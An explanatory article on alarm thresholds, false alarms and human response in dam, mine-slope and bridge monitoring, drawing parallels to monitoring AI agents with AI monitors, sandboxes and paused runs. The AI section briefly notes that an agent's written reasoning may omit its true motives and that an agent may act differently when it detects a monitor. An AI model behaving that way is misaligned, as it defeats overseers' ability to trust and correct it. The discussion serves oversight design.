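# Automated alarms and human decisions: structural and geotechnical monitoring compared with AI incident response

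## What monitoring software does and what it leaves to people

Engineers fit dams, bridges, tunnels, mine walls and unstable hillsides with instruments and use software to read the instruments. This is called structural health monitoring for bridges and buildings, and geotechnical monitoring for soil, rock and earth dams. The software takes readings day and night and compares each one with a threshold that someone set in advance. A reading beyond the threshold raises an alarm, usually a message to the staff on duty. A person then decides whether to believe the alarm, and whether to order a repair, restrict the use of the structure, shut it down or leave it alone.

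Companies that run AI systems now also have to divide this work between software and people. Their software can flag suspicious behaviour by an AI system, and a person or an automated process then has to stop that system or let it continue. Structural and geotechnical engineers settled on their own division over decades, for reasons to do with water, rock and steel. How much of it applies to AI depends on what those reasons were and how good they are.

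### One reading, from sensor to decision

A piezometer in an earth dam measures the pressure of water in the soil. Rising pressure weakens soil and can be an early sign of a slide or an internal leak. *Automated Dam Monitoring Systems* (Sharma, Perez-Saiz and colleagues, 2000), a guideline of the International Commission on Large Dams, describes what happens to the piezometer's signal. The sequence it describes still applies, although its recommendation of floppy disks is out of date.

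A unit near the instrument supplies it with power, samples its electrical signal and converts the signal to a number. A central computer checks whether this raw number is within the range the instrument can measure. It then converts the number into an engineering quantity, using an equation and calibration constants specific to that instrument. For example, a pressure of 150 kilopascals is equivalent to a column of water about 15 metres high. The software compares the value with the dam safety engineer's limits only after this conversion. The engineer sets these limits either as a fixed interval or as an allowed deviation from what a model of the dam predicts.

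Readings have two limits, an allowable range and an alarm value. If a run of readings leaves the allowable range without reaching the alarm value, and later readings return to the range, the outlying ones are marked as questionable and someone has to explain them. If later readings stay outside the range or drift further, they need careful analysis. A reading past the alarm value raises an alarm.

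The software also stores its measurements for people to review later. It keeps the raw numbers permanently so that engineers can recompute everything if they find a calibration fault. Hourly readings go into temporary files that newer ones replace, but if a reading exceeds its limits, nobody may delete the file until the dam safety engineer has diagnosed the problem.

Sharma and colleagues write that alarms "very rarely act directly" on the systems that alert others, and more often warn the dam safety engineer. They want alarms to go only to safety staff, because real problems will be mixed with false alarms. The engineer can order a test of the monitoring system, send someone to read the instruments by hand, or have the dam inspected for new cracks and cloudy seepage. If the danger is real, the options range from repairing a drain to holding the reservoir at a lower level to drawing it down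 in an emergency.

Monitoring of other structures follows the same sequence at a different pace. *Evaluation of Steel Bridges (Volume I)* (Wipf, 2007) describes a system built for the Iowa Department of Transportation to help find fatigue cracks. Fibre-optic sensors at critical points on a bridge measure strain, which is how much the steel stretches under load. The software uses measured data to establish how the bridge normally responds to traffic, then compares new data with that pattern. At set intervals it generates a report for the bridge's owner, who interprets it and decides what to do.

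Landslide alarms involve more people. Casagli, Guzzetti and colleagues (2017), in *Hydrological Risk*, describe an alarm going to a chain of people that begins with technicians and experts and can end with officials and politicians. The process starts with checking whether the sensors agree with one another and may end in an evacuation. At each level, a crisis unit follows a decision tree to pass the warning on or stop it. They add that some warnings go out automatically.

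### Warning systems and alarm systems

Geoprevent, a Swiss company that builds monitoring systems for avalanches, rockfall and debris flows (fast streams of mud and rock), calls that exception an *alarm system*. Its guide *Monitoring systems for gravitative natural hazards* (2022), which the Swiss Federal Railways initiated, distinguishes alarm systems from the company's other type of product, *warning systems*. A warning system measures the signs that precede an event and passes them to experts and decision makers, who have hours to weeks to act. An alarm system detects the event itself, seconds to minutes before it arrives, and closes the road or sounds the siren without human intervention. Geoprevent's reason for leaving people out is that there is no time to evaluate options.

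In ordinary engineering use, an alarm is a message, but in the Swiss sense an "alarm system" is equipment that carries out an automatic stop. Geoprevent would class the dam alarms in the international guideline as part of a warning system. Its web page *Early Warning* credits the distinction between alarm and warning systems to research by Sättele and others from 2012. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2016) also classifies systems by their degree of automation, with forecasting systems as a third class.

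One site can need both types. Above the Swiss village of Bondo, a system monitors a rock face for slow movement that could release large amounts of debris into the valley, and experts read the measurements. A separate system in the valley warns residents and road users once a debris flow is on its way.

The two share much of their hardware. In the layout that Geoprevent describes, the data logger can also switch traffic lights and gates. For dams, Campbell Scientific's *Dam Monitoring*, a manufacturer's product page, advertises loggers that control external devices in response to measurements. So a dam owner whose logger only sends a text message has chosen that arrangement. The "very rarely" in the international guideline reflects how the profession prefers to work, since the equipment would also allow automatic control.

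Even an automated response can be too slow, though. A rockfall alarm system has to detect the rock and close the gate before the rock reaches the road. If the gate can't close in time, removing the human from the decision doesn't help.

### Why the decision usually stays with people

Slow processes give people time to decide, and every other reason for leaving decisions to them depends on this one. An engineer who has two weeks before a creeping slope might fail loses little by spending a day on checks, but if it might fail in forty seconds, even good judgement is useless. Slow and fast processes can occur at the same site. In *Slope performance monitoring*, a 2020 conference keynote on open-pit mines, Sharon cautions that small rockfalls can come quickly and without warning, and that slopes in hard rock can accelerate rapidly to failure. Once a block has begun to slide, even an instrument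 that works perfectly may not give people enough time to leave, so mines keep them away beforehand with barricades and remote-controlled machines. The argument from time is strong where the hazard is slow, but it requires someone to know in advance that the hazard is slow.

Readings can also be wrong, or accurate but misleading. Sharon describes a mine wall where radar shows movement but prisms (reflectors tracked by a surveying instrument) show almost none. The radar has picked up loose material crumbling off the surface, while the prisms, anchored a metre into the wall, correctly show that the mass behind is stable. The Texas regulator TCEQ's *Instrumentation and Monitoring Guidelines* gives a similar example for dams, in which seepage has increased, but only because the reservoir is high, and the designers expected the increase.

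Radar can also underestimate movement, because it measures only movement towards or away from itself. A slope that slides across its line of sight may fail before the radar detects much.

This is a good reason not to empty a reservoir based on one sensor, but a weaker reason to avoid automation in general, because software can compare instruments too. Sharma and colleagues expect that an alarm from a single sensor usually comes from an equipment fault or a situation that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. They regard alarms from several instruments over several successive readings as a completely different matter, but still ask for a thorough check, since a fault in the unit that controls those instruments could produce the same pattern. Geoprevent, whose systems do act alone, recommends at least two sensors per channel for detecting debris flows. This argument against automation becomes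 weaker as the sensors become more independent.

A technician who walks the dam to read its instruments can also notice things the software does not record, such as a wet patch, a new crack or an excavator parked on the crest. Sharma and colleagues list the loss of that observer among the disadvantages of automation, and they worry about a "file and forget" attitude among staff who receive more data than they can use. Professional bodies routinely say that monitoring still depends on people. *Instrumentation*, a National Academies Press chapter from the early 1980s on existing dams, concludes from experience that no automatic warning system can replace engineering judgement. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Instrumentation of Embankment Dams and Levees* (2020) likewise holds that instruments cannot substitute for skilled, diligent and responsible people.

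These statements are based on experience, and no measured comparison of people and software supports them. They are most convincing about diagnosis, because working out why the pressure has risen and what to repair takes knowledge that can't be reduced to a threshold. Holding traffic for ten minutes while someone finds out takes much less knowledge. Sharon calls personnel the most important component of any slope monitoring programme, but also lists distraction, boredom with routine, a limited attention span and complacency as their weaknesses.

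Stopping production costs money, and for Sharon the main benefit of reliable monitoring is that a mine can keep working because its engineers understand the slope, whereas a mine without data would have to stop. Repeated false alarms also lead an operation to stop believing its geotechnical staff. These are fair reasons to want a considered decision when an action is expensive or can itself do harm, as when drawing a reservoir down too fast makes the upstream face of an earth dam slide. They are also the reasons that deserve the most suspicion, because the person weighing the expense of stopping generally works for the organisation that would pay for it. Sharon notes that operators often set thresholds too high because they want fewer false alarms.

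Regulators place duties on named professionals, but legal responsibility is a weaker reason than one might expect for leaving the response to an alarm to a person. Under Montana Dam Safety's *Instrumentation Review*, a technical note from the state's regulator, the engineer who carries out a dam's five-year evaluation must review all available monitoring data and should assess whether the current threshold and action levels are adequate. This periodic duty does not settle who, or what, should act on a reading in the middle of the night. A person must be responsible for the decision, but it is much less clear that the person must be awake when it takes effect. An engineer can answer for an automatic stop, as well as for a telephone call, by approving the conditions under which it operates.

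### The trigger action response plan

People can make part of a decision before the alarm comes. Mine and dam operators write much of it down in a trigger action response plan, a table that ties each alarm level to actions and to the people responsible for them. Such plans are now an ordinary part of emergency planning for tailings dams, which hold back the ground-up waste from mining. *Developing and Reviewing Emergency Preparedness Response Plans for Tailings Dams* (van der Merwe and Dennis, 2025) includes them among the key components of an emergency plan, along with studies of what would happen if the dam broke.

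Casagli and colleagues report between one and five levels for landslides, and the mines Sharon describes may use three, called alert, alarm and evacuate. The sample below uses invented figures to continue the earth dam piezometer example. A real plan would have a row for every important instrument.

| Level | Trigger | Action | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pressure below 15 m of water | Routine readings and inspections | Technician |
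| 1 | 15 to 17 m, or no reading for 24 hours | Read the piezometer by hand; measure every hour | Technician on duty |
| 2 | 17 to 18 m, or neighbouring piezometers rising together | Inspect the dam the same day; stop filling the reservoir | Dam safety engineer |
| 3 | Above 18 m, or new cloudy seepage below the dam | Draw the reservoir down; clear the area downstream; call the emergency services | Site manager |

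Missing data is a trigger at level 1. Sharon lists it among the usual triggers, along with bad weather and what inspectors see on their rounds, so a person's observation can activate a plan as well as a sensor reading. The last column shows the design choice between warning and alarm systems. If "site manager" were replaced with "software" wired to a siren, that row would describe an automatic stop. Campbell Scientific sells loggers that already activate alarms according to such a plan.

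According to Sharon, the response depends on whether the workforce believes that following the written plan will keep people safe. The people responsible should therefore help write the plan, train on it and sign it, and the plan has to take account of their experience and availability.

### Agents, monitors, sandboxes and pauses

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An *AI agent* is a large language model working on a task with many steps. A program gives the model the task and some tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or something interrupts it. Each attempt at a task is called a *run* and can last minutes or days. An agent can issue many commands before a human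 responder gets to a computer.

An *AI monitor* checks text, much as a piezometer measures water pressure. It reviews the agent's commands, their output and, where the operator has access to it, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. The monitor is often another AI model, instructed to look for particular kinds of trouble, such as an attempt to open files unrelated to the task. It returns a score or a verdict. The operator sets a threshold on the score, and the sequence of alarm, responder and decision is then the same as in geotechnical monitoring. However, the text is less dependable than a pressure reading, because written reasoning may omit what actually led to an action. Measuring water pressure also doesn't change it, whereas an agent may behave differently when something in its input indicates that a monitor is present.

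A *sandbox* is an isolated test environment, typically a simulated computer with copies of data and little or no connection to the outside. An agent can delete files or crash the system inside it without harming anything that matters. Like a barricade under a loose rock face, a sandbox limits the damage before any alarm has gone off, and it gives the responder time while it holds.

*Pausing a run* means that the surrounding program stops executing the agent's commands but keeps the record, the files and the state of the machine. A responder can read what happened and then resume or end the run. Pausing is a far smaller step than withdrawing the model from all its users, and other runs of the model continue. It can still do some damage, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. A pause also does not undo anything the agent has already done, such as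 sending an email. If the agent started a program on another machine, that program keeps running until someone finds and stops it.

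## Setting thresholds and tying them to responses

If a threshold in a trigger action response plan is too low, staff get false alarms, and if it is too high, the alarm comes too late or never. Engineers can base a threshold on a design calculation, how the structure normally behaves or records of past failures. Many thresholds combine these sources, and operators have never tested a large share of them.

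### Where the numbers come from

Setting a threshold by design calculation works best where engineers know how the structure would fail. For an earth dam, they can calculate the embankment's stability at each water pressure and set the alarm value below the pressure at which the margin of safety becomes too small. The alarm value then has a clear physical meaning, but any error in the assumed soil strength carries over into it.

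Thresholds for rock slopes are harder to calculate, so mines often base them on earlier collapses. Coetsee, Armstrong and Terbrugge describe a simple method in *The use of strain threshold in slope stability trigger action response plans*. They define the strain of a slope as the distance its face has moved divided by the slope's height. An engineer who knows the strain at which similar slopes collapsed can multiply it by the height of a new slope to get a displacement threshold. At 3% strain, a slope 100 metres high has moved 3 metres.

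Published strains and velocities for failing slopes vary so widely that a mine that copies one from a table is mostly guessing. Slopes that slid on a single plane of weakness collapsed at strains from about 0.03% to 3%, so a 100-metre slope might fail after moving 30 millimetres or 3 metres. The velocities that Coetsee and colleagues collect for slopes close to collapse vary just as much, from 10 to 1,000 mm a day, partly because researchers averaged the movement over different periods.

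Engineers can base a threshold on normal behaviour without a theory of failure. They record the structure's movement for long enough to learn its usual range, and set the alarm outside that range. Calderon and Barnes, in *Threshold assessment of low displacement rates through slow movement analysis*, a 2025 paper from the mining company BHP, stress that small movements are often a normal part of a working pit. They took 18 sets of radar data from iron ore mines in Western Australia and compared scans one to five days apart, so that very slow movement would show up. They then grouped more than 2,000 records by pattern of movement, including records from areas that stayed stable. A study of collapses alone can show how early a threshold would have raised the alarm, but records from stable areas are needed to show how often it would have raised a false alarm.

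### Displacement, velocity and inverse velocity

A displacement alarm goes off when a point on a slope has moved more than a set distance, either since monitoring began or within a fixed period. It is good for detecting that a slope has started to move but poor at predicting collapse, because it is hard to know how far a slope can move before it gives way. In their 2020 conference paper *Trigger action response plan development and optimisation at the Bingham Canyon Mine*, Bakken, Chapin and Abrahams therefore recommend using displacement only for the lowest alarm levels. A velocity alarm depends on how fast the point is moving, which is usually a better guide to collapse because many slopes accelerate first.

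The inverse velocity method uses that acceleration to forecast the date of collapse. Inverse velocity is one divided by velocity, so it shrinks as the slope speeds up. Suppose a slope moves at 2 mm a day on day 0 and 4 mm a day on day 5. The inverse velocities are 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/4 = 0.25. A straight line through these two points falls by 0.25 every five days, so it reaches zero on day 10, the forecast date of collapse. On the same line, the slope would be moving at 10 mm a day on day 8 and 20 mm a day on day 9. A velocity alarm set at 20 mm a day would therefore give one day's notice, whereas the forecast was available on day 5.

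Any two points lie on a straight line, so engineers need many more readings to find out whether the real plot is straight. Small errors also move the predicted date a lot. If the velocity on day 5 were really 4.5 mm a day, the line would reach zero on day 9. If it were 3.5 mm a day, the line would reach zero between days 11 and 12.

Averaging velocity makes the forecast collapse time too late. On an accelerating slope, the average over the past 24 hours is lower than the present velocity. It is roughly the velocity of half a day ago, so the forecast is about half a day late. In *Slope stability radar alarm threshold validation at Telfer gold mine*, Saunders, Nicoll and Christensen (2016) applied the method to past collapses at a mine in Western Australia. When they averaged velocities over 12 to 24 hours, the forecast time was as much as 14 hours after the actual collapse. One-hour averages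 gave forecast times between two hours early and three hours late, but short averages are noisier.

The straight-line forecast also depends on whatever drives the slope staying the same. Before a 35,000-tonne collapse at Telfer in January 2015, an excavator was digging near the foot of the wall, and the wall accelerated to 20 mm a day. When the excavator stopped, the wall slowed down. A line fitted to those slowing readings would have moved away from zero and given no collapse date. Twelve hours before the collapse, the excavator started again, and the wall accelerated to about 59 mm a day and failed. Conversely, a slope that people have drained or propped up may slow down and stand past its forecast collapse date. Some slopes, as Coetsee and colleagues note, collapse within minutes to days with hardly any acceleration, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

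Since radar misses movement across its line of sight, one velocity threshold can also give very different amounts of warning on different parts of a slope. In *A proactive approach to slope failure alarming by utilising velocity ratio*, Putra, Yudono and colleagues reconstructed a collapse in which the radar faced one part of the slope and viewed another at a steep angle. An alarm at 50 mm a day would have gone off about 24 hours before the collapse in the first part but only six hours before it in the second. They propose using the *velocity ratio*, the current velocity divided by an earlier velocity at the same point. If the radar picks up only 30% of the true movement, both velocities are reduced by the same factor, which cancels out. A threshold of 7 on this ratio would have given 10 to 12 hours' warning everywhere on that slope. This result comes from one collapse, and the ratio is useful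 only once a slope is already moving.

### Testing the thresholds at Telfer

Saunders and colleagues, who worked for the radar's manufacturer and the mine's owner, write that mines seldom test their alarm thresholds, which are often arbitrary or loosely based on experience. To test some thresholds at Telfer, they analysed 15 past collapses and used the radar data to work out how long before each collapse a given alarm would have gone off. They considered less than one hour too short to warn people and clear the area, and wanted more than three hours.

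| Alarm threshold | Average notice | Shortest notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm an hour | 7.0 hours | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 2 mm an hour | 2.7 hours | None |
| 3 mm an hour | 2.3 hours | None |

A threshold of 1 mm an hour, with velocity averaged over one hour, produced frequent unwanted alarms from noise. *Slope Stability Radar Alarm Threshold Validation at Telfer Gold Mine* (Cabrejo and Saunders, 2021), a later summary from the manufacturer, reports that the mine had already tried this setting with limited success. The usable range was narrow, and nobody could have guessed it from a general table. The best threshold was only half a millimetre an hour higher, and at half a millimetre above that, at least one collapse would have come with no warning.

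An alternative is to raise the alarm after 4 mm of movement in four hours. This is the same average rate as 1 mm an hour, but the longer period smooths out much of the noise. It gave 6.3 hours' notice on average, but only 49 minutes' notice of one very small rockfall.

Even the best velocity threshold gave less than three hours' warning in some cases. Saunders and colleagues chose and tested it on the same collapses, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They caution that the sample is small and that slopes fail in different ways. Telfer's rock is hard and brittle and fails quickly, so a mine in soft rock would need different values. The finding that applies to other mines is that those with records of their own collapses can test their thresholds at little cost, but most of them don't.

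### A separate plan for each instability

Bingham Canyon is a copper mine near Salt Lake City, Utah, and one of the largest open pits in the world. Its operator accepts some movement in the steep walls because preventing all of it would cost too much. Eight engineers and four technicians watch the pit with eleven radars and many other instruments.

A general response plan covers the whole pit and applies to any new patch of movement. When a patch becomes a serious risk, the team writes a plan for that patch alone. Bakken and colleagues, who work for the operator, say the team considers how the slope is likely to fail, how it has behaved before, how far the debris could travel and how long the mine needs to clear the area. They describe three such plans with widely different main triggers.

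| | Jordan Slide | Lark Quartzite | O-Slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of slope | Broken, soil-like rock that moved gradually for months | Shallow wedge that can fail about 12 days after it starts to move | Deep block that has moved for years |
| Level 2 | 18 to 114 mm a day | 2.5 to 5 mm a day | Above 1.3 mm a day |
| Level 3 | Above 114 mm a day, or velocity ratio above 1.3 | Above 5 mm a day, or velocity ratio above 2.0 | Above 19 mm a day, or velocity ratio above 1.5 over 48 hours |
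| Level 4 | Failure forecast within 36 hours | Failure forecast within two days | Failure forecast within seven days |

Movement of 10 mm a day is routine on the Jordan Slide. The mine stops mining on the O-Slide if it moves that fast, and clears the area below the Lark Quartzite if the ground there does. The O-Slide's level 2 threshold is low because a collapse could cut off the bottom of the pit, and the team wants time to prevent one. When the O-Slide accelerated in March 2019, the mine paused digging at its foot, removed weight from the top and built a rock buttress below. By July the movement was slowing.

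The Jordan Slide shows how the team sets a threshold by working backwards from the response. The road to the pit bottom ran below the slide, so closing it early would have stopped much of the mine's production. A computer model of the worst case predicted that the debris would stop behind an earth bank above the road, and the operations staff confirmed that they could clear the pit bottom in under three hours. The team therefore kept the road open until the inverse velocity method forecast failure within 24 hours. On 8 October 2019, after everyone had left, about 330,000 tonnes came down in less than a minute, and the bank held all of it.

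Although no one was hurt, the team decided that it had left too little time. The slide had failed earlier than each forecast predicted, and for the last two hours it moved too fast for the radars to measure. The team has since changed the trigger from 24 to 36 hours.

Some of the mine's triggers don't depend on measured movement. Typically, 25 mm of rain in 24 hours puts a rain-sensitive slope at level 3. Losing real-time monitoring puts it at level 4, the same level as an expected collapse, so that an instrument fault can't go unnoticed while people are below the slope. The plans also set conditions for lowering a level, usually at least 24 hours of steady movement. This all comes from the operator's own account, and three cases are too few to show how often such plans fail. But the operator gives the reasoning behind each number, so others can check it, which they can't do for most thresholds.

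### The 2013 landslide

Six years before the Jordan Slide, the same mine had a far larger collapse. Early in 2013 its instruments showed that part of the north-eastern wall was accelerating. *Massive landslide at Utah copper mine generates wealth of geophysical data* (Pankow, Moore and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the mine closed and removed a visitor centre on the moving ground. On 10 April the movement became so strong that the operator evacuated the area and announced in a press release that failure was imminent. The first rock avalanche came about seven hours later, at 9:30 p.m., and the second an hour and a half after that. Each lasted around 90 seconds. Together they were probably the largest non-volcanic landslide in modern North American history, and nobody was hurt.

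The mine had forecast the failure two months ahead, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2017), which cites Brad Ross, a leader of the mine's geotechnical planning. But Williams, Ross and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of historic InSAR monitoring data prior to the Manefay Slide* that engineers underestimated both the mass of rock and the distance it would travel because they had not properly understood how the wall would fail. The debris closed the main road into the pit and damaged 14 haul trucks and three shovels in places the mine had expected to be safe.

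An earlier university study of satellite radar data had detected movement at the top of the slope in 2008, which had eased by 2009. When the mine received the results in 2010, it inspected the area and installed more prisms. Williams and colleagues later processed the old satellite data with newer methods and found that the area moving in 2008 and 2009 had roughly the same outline as the eventual landslide. They think that knowing this could have led to a different mine plan, but this is a judgment in hindsight, based on methods the mine did not have in 2010.

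The case is fair evidence that velocity alarms can get people out in time, but it also shows their limits. A forecast of when a slope will fail does not include how much material will fall or where it will stop, so a well-timed evacuation can still clear the wrong area. Bakken and colleagues now advise modelling the worst case and adding extra space between the predicted debris and the edge of the cleared area.

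### A damage index for bridges

On a bridge, engineers often watch the natural frequencies, which are the rates at which the structure vibrates when traffic or wind sets it in motion. Damage that makes the bridge less stiff changes these frequencies. Kamali, Quqa and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing false alarms in structural health monitoring systems by exploiting time information*, combine several of them into a single number called a *damage index*. They first record a baseline, generally a year long, while the bridge is presumably sound. The index then measures how far a new set of frequencies lies from the baseline average, relative to the usual variation. For one frequency it is

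damage index = |new frequency − average| ÷ standard deviation

If the average is 4.00 hertz and the standard deviation is 0.02, a reading of 3.94 has an index of 3. For several frequencies, the formula becomes √((f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ)), where f is the list of new frequencies and μ is the list of averages. S is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each frequency varies and how closely the frequencies vary together.

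Two probabilities describe how good a threshold on this index is. The *false alarm probability* is the share of readings from a sound bridge that exceed the threshold, and the *probability of detection* is the share of readings from a damaged bridge that exceed it. Lowering the threshold raises both, so moving it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In a simulated example, Kamali and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of readings from the sound bridge exceeded it, and it caught 62% of readings from the damaged one. A lower threshold caught 75% but raised the false alarm probability to 11.5%.

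Using several readings can work better than using one, because damage persists and much of the noise does not. In the method that Kamali and colleagues propose, a reading above the threshold starts a count instead of immediately raising an alarm. The software then calculates how likely an undamaged bridge would be to produce as many exceedances as it has counted, and raises an alarm if that probability is below a limit, here 1%. One exceedance has a probability of 5%, so it doesn't trigger an alarm. A second in the very next reading does, because it brings the probability down to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. In the simulation, this method cut false alarms from 5% to about 1% and left detection at 62%. It can delay an alarm by up to nine readings, which is acceptable for slow damage but too long for a bridge that is about to fall.

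### The alarm load

Even a small chance of a false alarm produces many alarms when there are many readings. If a site's software reads 200 sensors every hour, and each reading has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the 4,800 daily readings produce an average of 4.8 false alarms a day. If a real event occurs once every two years, the staff receive about 3,500 false alarms for each real event.

If the software raises an alarm only when the same sensor exceeds its threshold twice in a row, the chance of two false exceedances is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the two-year total of false alarms drops from about 3,500 to about 3.5. That reduction seems well worth an hour's delay.

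This depends, however, on the errors being independent, and they often aren't. If heat pushes a reading over its threshold, it will usually still be hot an hour later. If a false exceedance has an even chance of repeating at the next reading, the rule removes only half of the false alarms and leaves about 1,750. Requiring neighbouring sensors to agree doesn't help much either if the same heat affects them all.

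The assumption that exceedances are independent failed badly on the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, which engineers monitored for about a year and damaged deliberately before its demolition in 1998. Kamali and colleagues left out any correction for temperature to make the test harder. They set the threshold so that 10% of the baseline readings exceeded it, but 23% of later readings from the still undamaged bridge did. Their counting method reduced this to 11%. This still means that nearly half of the counts on the undamaged bridge ended in an alarm, although the method was supposed to react only to sequences with a probability below one in 100,000. The exceedances came in clusters, so calculations that treated them as independent were wrong by a huge factor.

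Engineers can correct the readings for temperature before comparing them with the threshold, or check them against a different kind of instrument that heat affects differently. Either helps more than a third or fourth reading from the same sensor. An operator told that a system has a false alarm rate of one in a million should ask whether somebody measured that rate or calculated it by multiplying the rates for single readings.

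### How false alarms change responders' behaviour

With 3.5 false alarms for each real one, about 22% of alarms are true. Experiments suggest that people respond poorly to warnings that are true this rarely. *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings* (Gil, Multer and Yeh, 2009) reports two experiments for the US Federal Railroad Administration. In one, eight people looked at pictures of a railway crossing with its gate down, chose whether to stop or drive on, and learned after each choice whether it had been correct. The share of true warnings varied from 23% to 97%.

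The participants stopped more often when more of the warnings were true, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two rates. They leaned towards caution, stopping at a somewhat higher rate than the rate of true warnings. But nothing in the pictures showed which warnings were true, so a person who drove past many false warnings drove past true ones too. This is the main harm of false alarms, and it applies to any responder who can't tell a true alarm from a false one without checking.

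The other experiment used a driving simulator, and its results are less clear. Drivers went around lowered gates more often when the warnings were less reliable. But when the warnings were working properly, drivers mostly obeyed them at every level of reliability, and the overall effect of reliability on compliance was not statistically significant. The drivers were paid to finish quickly, which may have encouraged them to take risks.

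Gil and colleagues also review earlier studies, most of which had similar results. In an experiment by Getty and others (1995), people tracking a target on a screen responded slowly to warnings when 25% were true and quickly when at least 50% were. In an experiment by Bliss and others (1995), some participants answered every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were. Outside the laboratory, researchers filmed five crossings in Ontario in the 1980s. At one, half of the activations were false and drivers broke the rules more often than at the others, though the researchers could not tell why from the recordings.

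Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but increases misses, which also affect how people use the system. In a driving study by Cotté and others (2001), drivers acted on warnings when false alarms were rare, but they relied on the absence of a warning only when the system seldom missed a danger. Users of a system with few false alarms and many misses therefore reasonably learn to keep checking for themselves.

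None of the participants were engineers on duty at a dam or a mine. They had seconds to decide, no training in the hazard and no professional duty to respond, so the exact percentages should not be applied to those settings. The direction of the effect probably does apply, and it fits Sharon's observation that after repeated false alarms, people at a mine stop believing its geotechnical staff. If anything, the experiments tested milder conditions, since their least reliable warnings were true about a quarter of the time, whereas about one alarm in 3,500 is true at the site with 200 sensors and no second reading.

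The Bingham Canyon mine limits the harm from false alarms by separating the alarm from the response. Its engineers set the radar alarms tighter than the levels in the response plans, so they learn of a change before the plan requires anyone to stop work. A false alarm at that stage takes some of an engineer's time but doesn't interrupt the miners. However, the dozen specialists who receive these alarms get most of the false ones, and they can learn to discount them like anyone else.

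## Checking an alarm and choosing between repair, restriction and shutdown

An engineer who receives an alarm has to check whether the danger is real and decide what to do about the bridge, road or village. That decision can't always wait until the checking is finished, because the danger may grow in the meantime.

### From the desk to the site

Verification usually starts with desk checks that take minutes and ends with checks that take days. The engineer first checks the instrument's power supply and connection and takes the reading again. If the instrument passes, an equipment fault is unlikely. If it fails, a repair may take hours, or months if the instrument is on a mountain. On Turtle Mountain in Alberta, Canada, geologists watch for a repeat of a rockslide that killed more than 70 people in 1903. Snow covers the peak from late October to May, and some sensor repairs have had to wait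 until it melts. The staff test the data links every working day, so when an alarm arrives they already know which parts of the system are working.

Comparing the sensor with its neighbours also takes minutes if the readings are automatic. This can rule out a fault in one instrument or the shifting of one loose block, but not a disturbance that affects all the sensors, such as lightning or ice. A different type of instrument can help rule that out, though the check may take a day if someone has to survey the site by hand.

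The engineer then checks whether the weather or activity at the site caused the alarm. This takes minutes if there are cameras and weather records, but hours if the engineer has to phone contractors. *Asset management, condition monitoring and Digital Twins* (Hagen and Andersen, 2024) describes two such checks on the Stavå bridge in Norway. In November 2021, a camera showed two excavators crossing at the moment of an unusually strong vibration, which explained it. Three years earlier, vibrations had reached about ten times their previous maximum, and the pattern fitted a column of heavy vehicles, probably military units leaving a NATO exercise. An inspection then found three new cracks, so an alarm with a known cause isn't necessarily false.

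Visual inspection can rule out visible damage, but only where the inspector looks. It takes hours to days, depending on travel, daylight and access. At Stavå, inspectors had to close a lane and control the traffic. This slowed vehicles, so the inspectors never saw how the bridge moved in normal use. Damage inside the concrete may show up in the vibrations before it is visible.

Engineering analysis takes longest, from a day or two for a quick study to weeks for a thorough one. Engineers work out what kind of damage would produce the readings, where it would be and how much strength the structure has left. They can rule out causes that don't fit and tell an inspector where to look, so it can help to do some of the analysis before the inspection, or to do both at once.

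### The Stavå bridge, April 2021

The Stavå bridge, a 100-metre concrete arch built in 1942, carried the main road between northern and southern Norway. Its owner, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, suspected that damage could develop quickly and began monitoring it in 2016. By 2021 the bridge had 21 accelerometers, which measure vibration, and eight gauges on its cracks and joints. The software calculated the average acceleration in each second and raised an alarm if the average exceeded 0.25 metres per second squared at any accelerometer. Normal traffic caused about one alarm a day.

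On Wednesday 7 April the alarms became more frequent, and by midday on Thursday they were less than 20 minutes apart. The analysts tested the monitoring system and found no fault. Sensors far apart on the bridge showed the same trend. Camera images confirmed that ordinary cars were now shaking the bridge as only lorries had before. Vibrations from road builders' blasting half a kilometre away seemed too weak to have caused this. The roads administration received the warning the same day.

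Its inspector went to the bridge on Friday morning, concentrated on the northern half, where the sensors had recorded the most movement, and found nothing. He was standing on the deck, which moved much less than the arch columns underneath. The bridge stayed open. Fewer lorries crossed at the weekend, and the readings levelled off but remained high.

The analysts spent the weekend studying the detailed recordings and found that the strongest shaking began a few tenths of a second after a northbound vehicle drove onto the bridge at its southern end. The impact travelled through the structure and shook the northern half hardest, which is why the inspector had gone there. Northbound vehicles enter on the eastern side, so the analysts suspected the south-east support.

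On Monday 12 April the administration discussed these findings with SAP, the company that supplied the monitoring software, and sent an inspector again. This time he found that the concrete under the south-east bearing had crushed and the support was gone. Each passing wheel was hammering the bridge and making the damage worse. He blocked the lane with his car and stayed until a company set up round-the-clock traffic control that evening.

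Hagen and Andersen write in their abstract that the administration closed the bridge, but they describe a partial closure in their detailed account. The eastern lane stayed shut, vehicles crossed one at a time, and weight limits forced heavy transport onto detours of up to five hours. Workers had an emergency ramp in place over the damaged end by 15 April, and a temporary replacement bridge opened the following March.

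Hagen works for SAP and Andersen for the roads administration, so both have an interest in presenting the monitoring as a success. The monitoring led an inspector to serious damage that he had missed three days earlier, but the bridge carried traffic for four days after the warning. The administration had no accepted way to infer a loss of strength from an acceleration, so it had no agreed point at which to restrict traffic. Hagen and Andersen's list of questions for an organisation in this position includes whom to call at night and what that person may decide.

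### When closing costs less than staying open

A simple rule for this decision compares two costs. Suppose that a structure left open has a probability *p* of failing during some period, that failure would cause a loss *L*, and that closing for the same period would cost *C*. Staying open then costs *p* × *L* on average, and closing costs *C*. Closing is cheaper when

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

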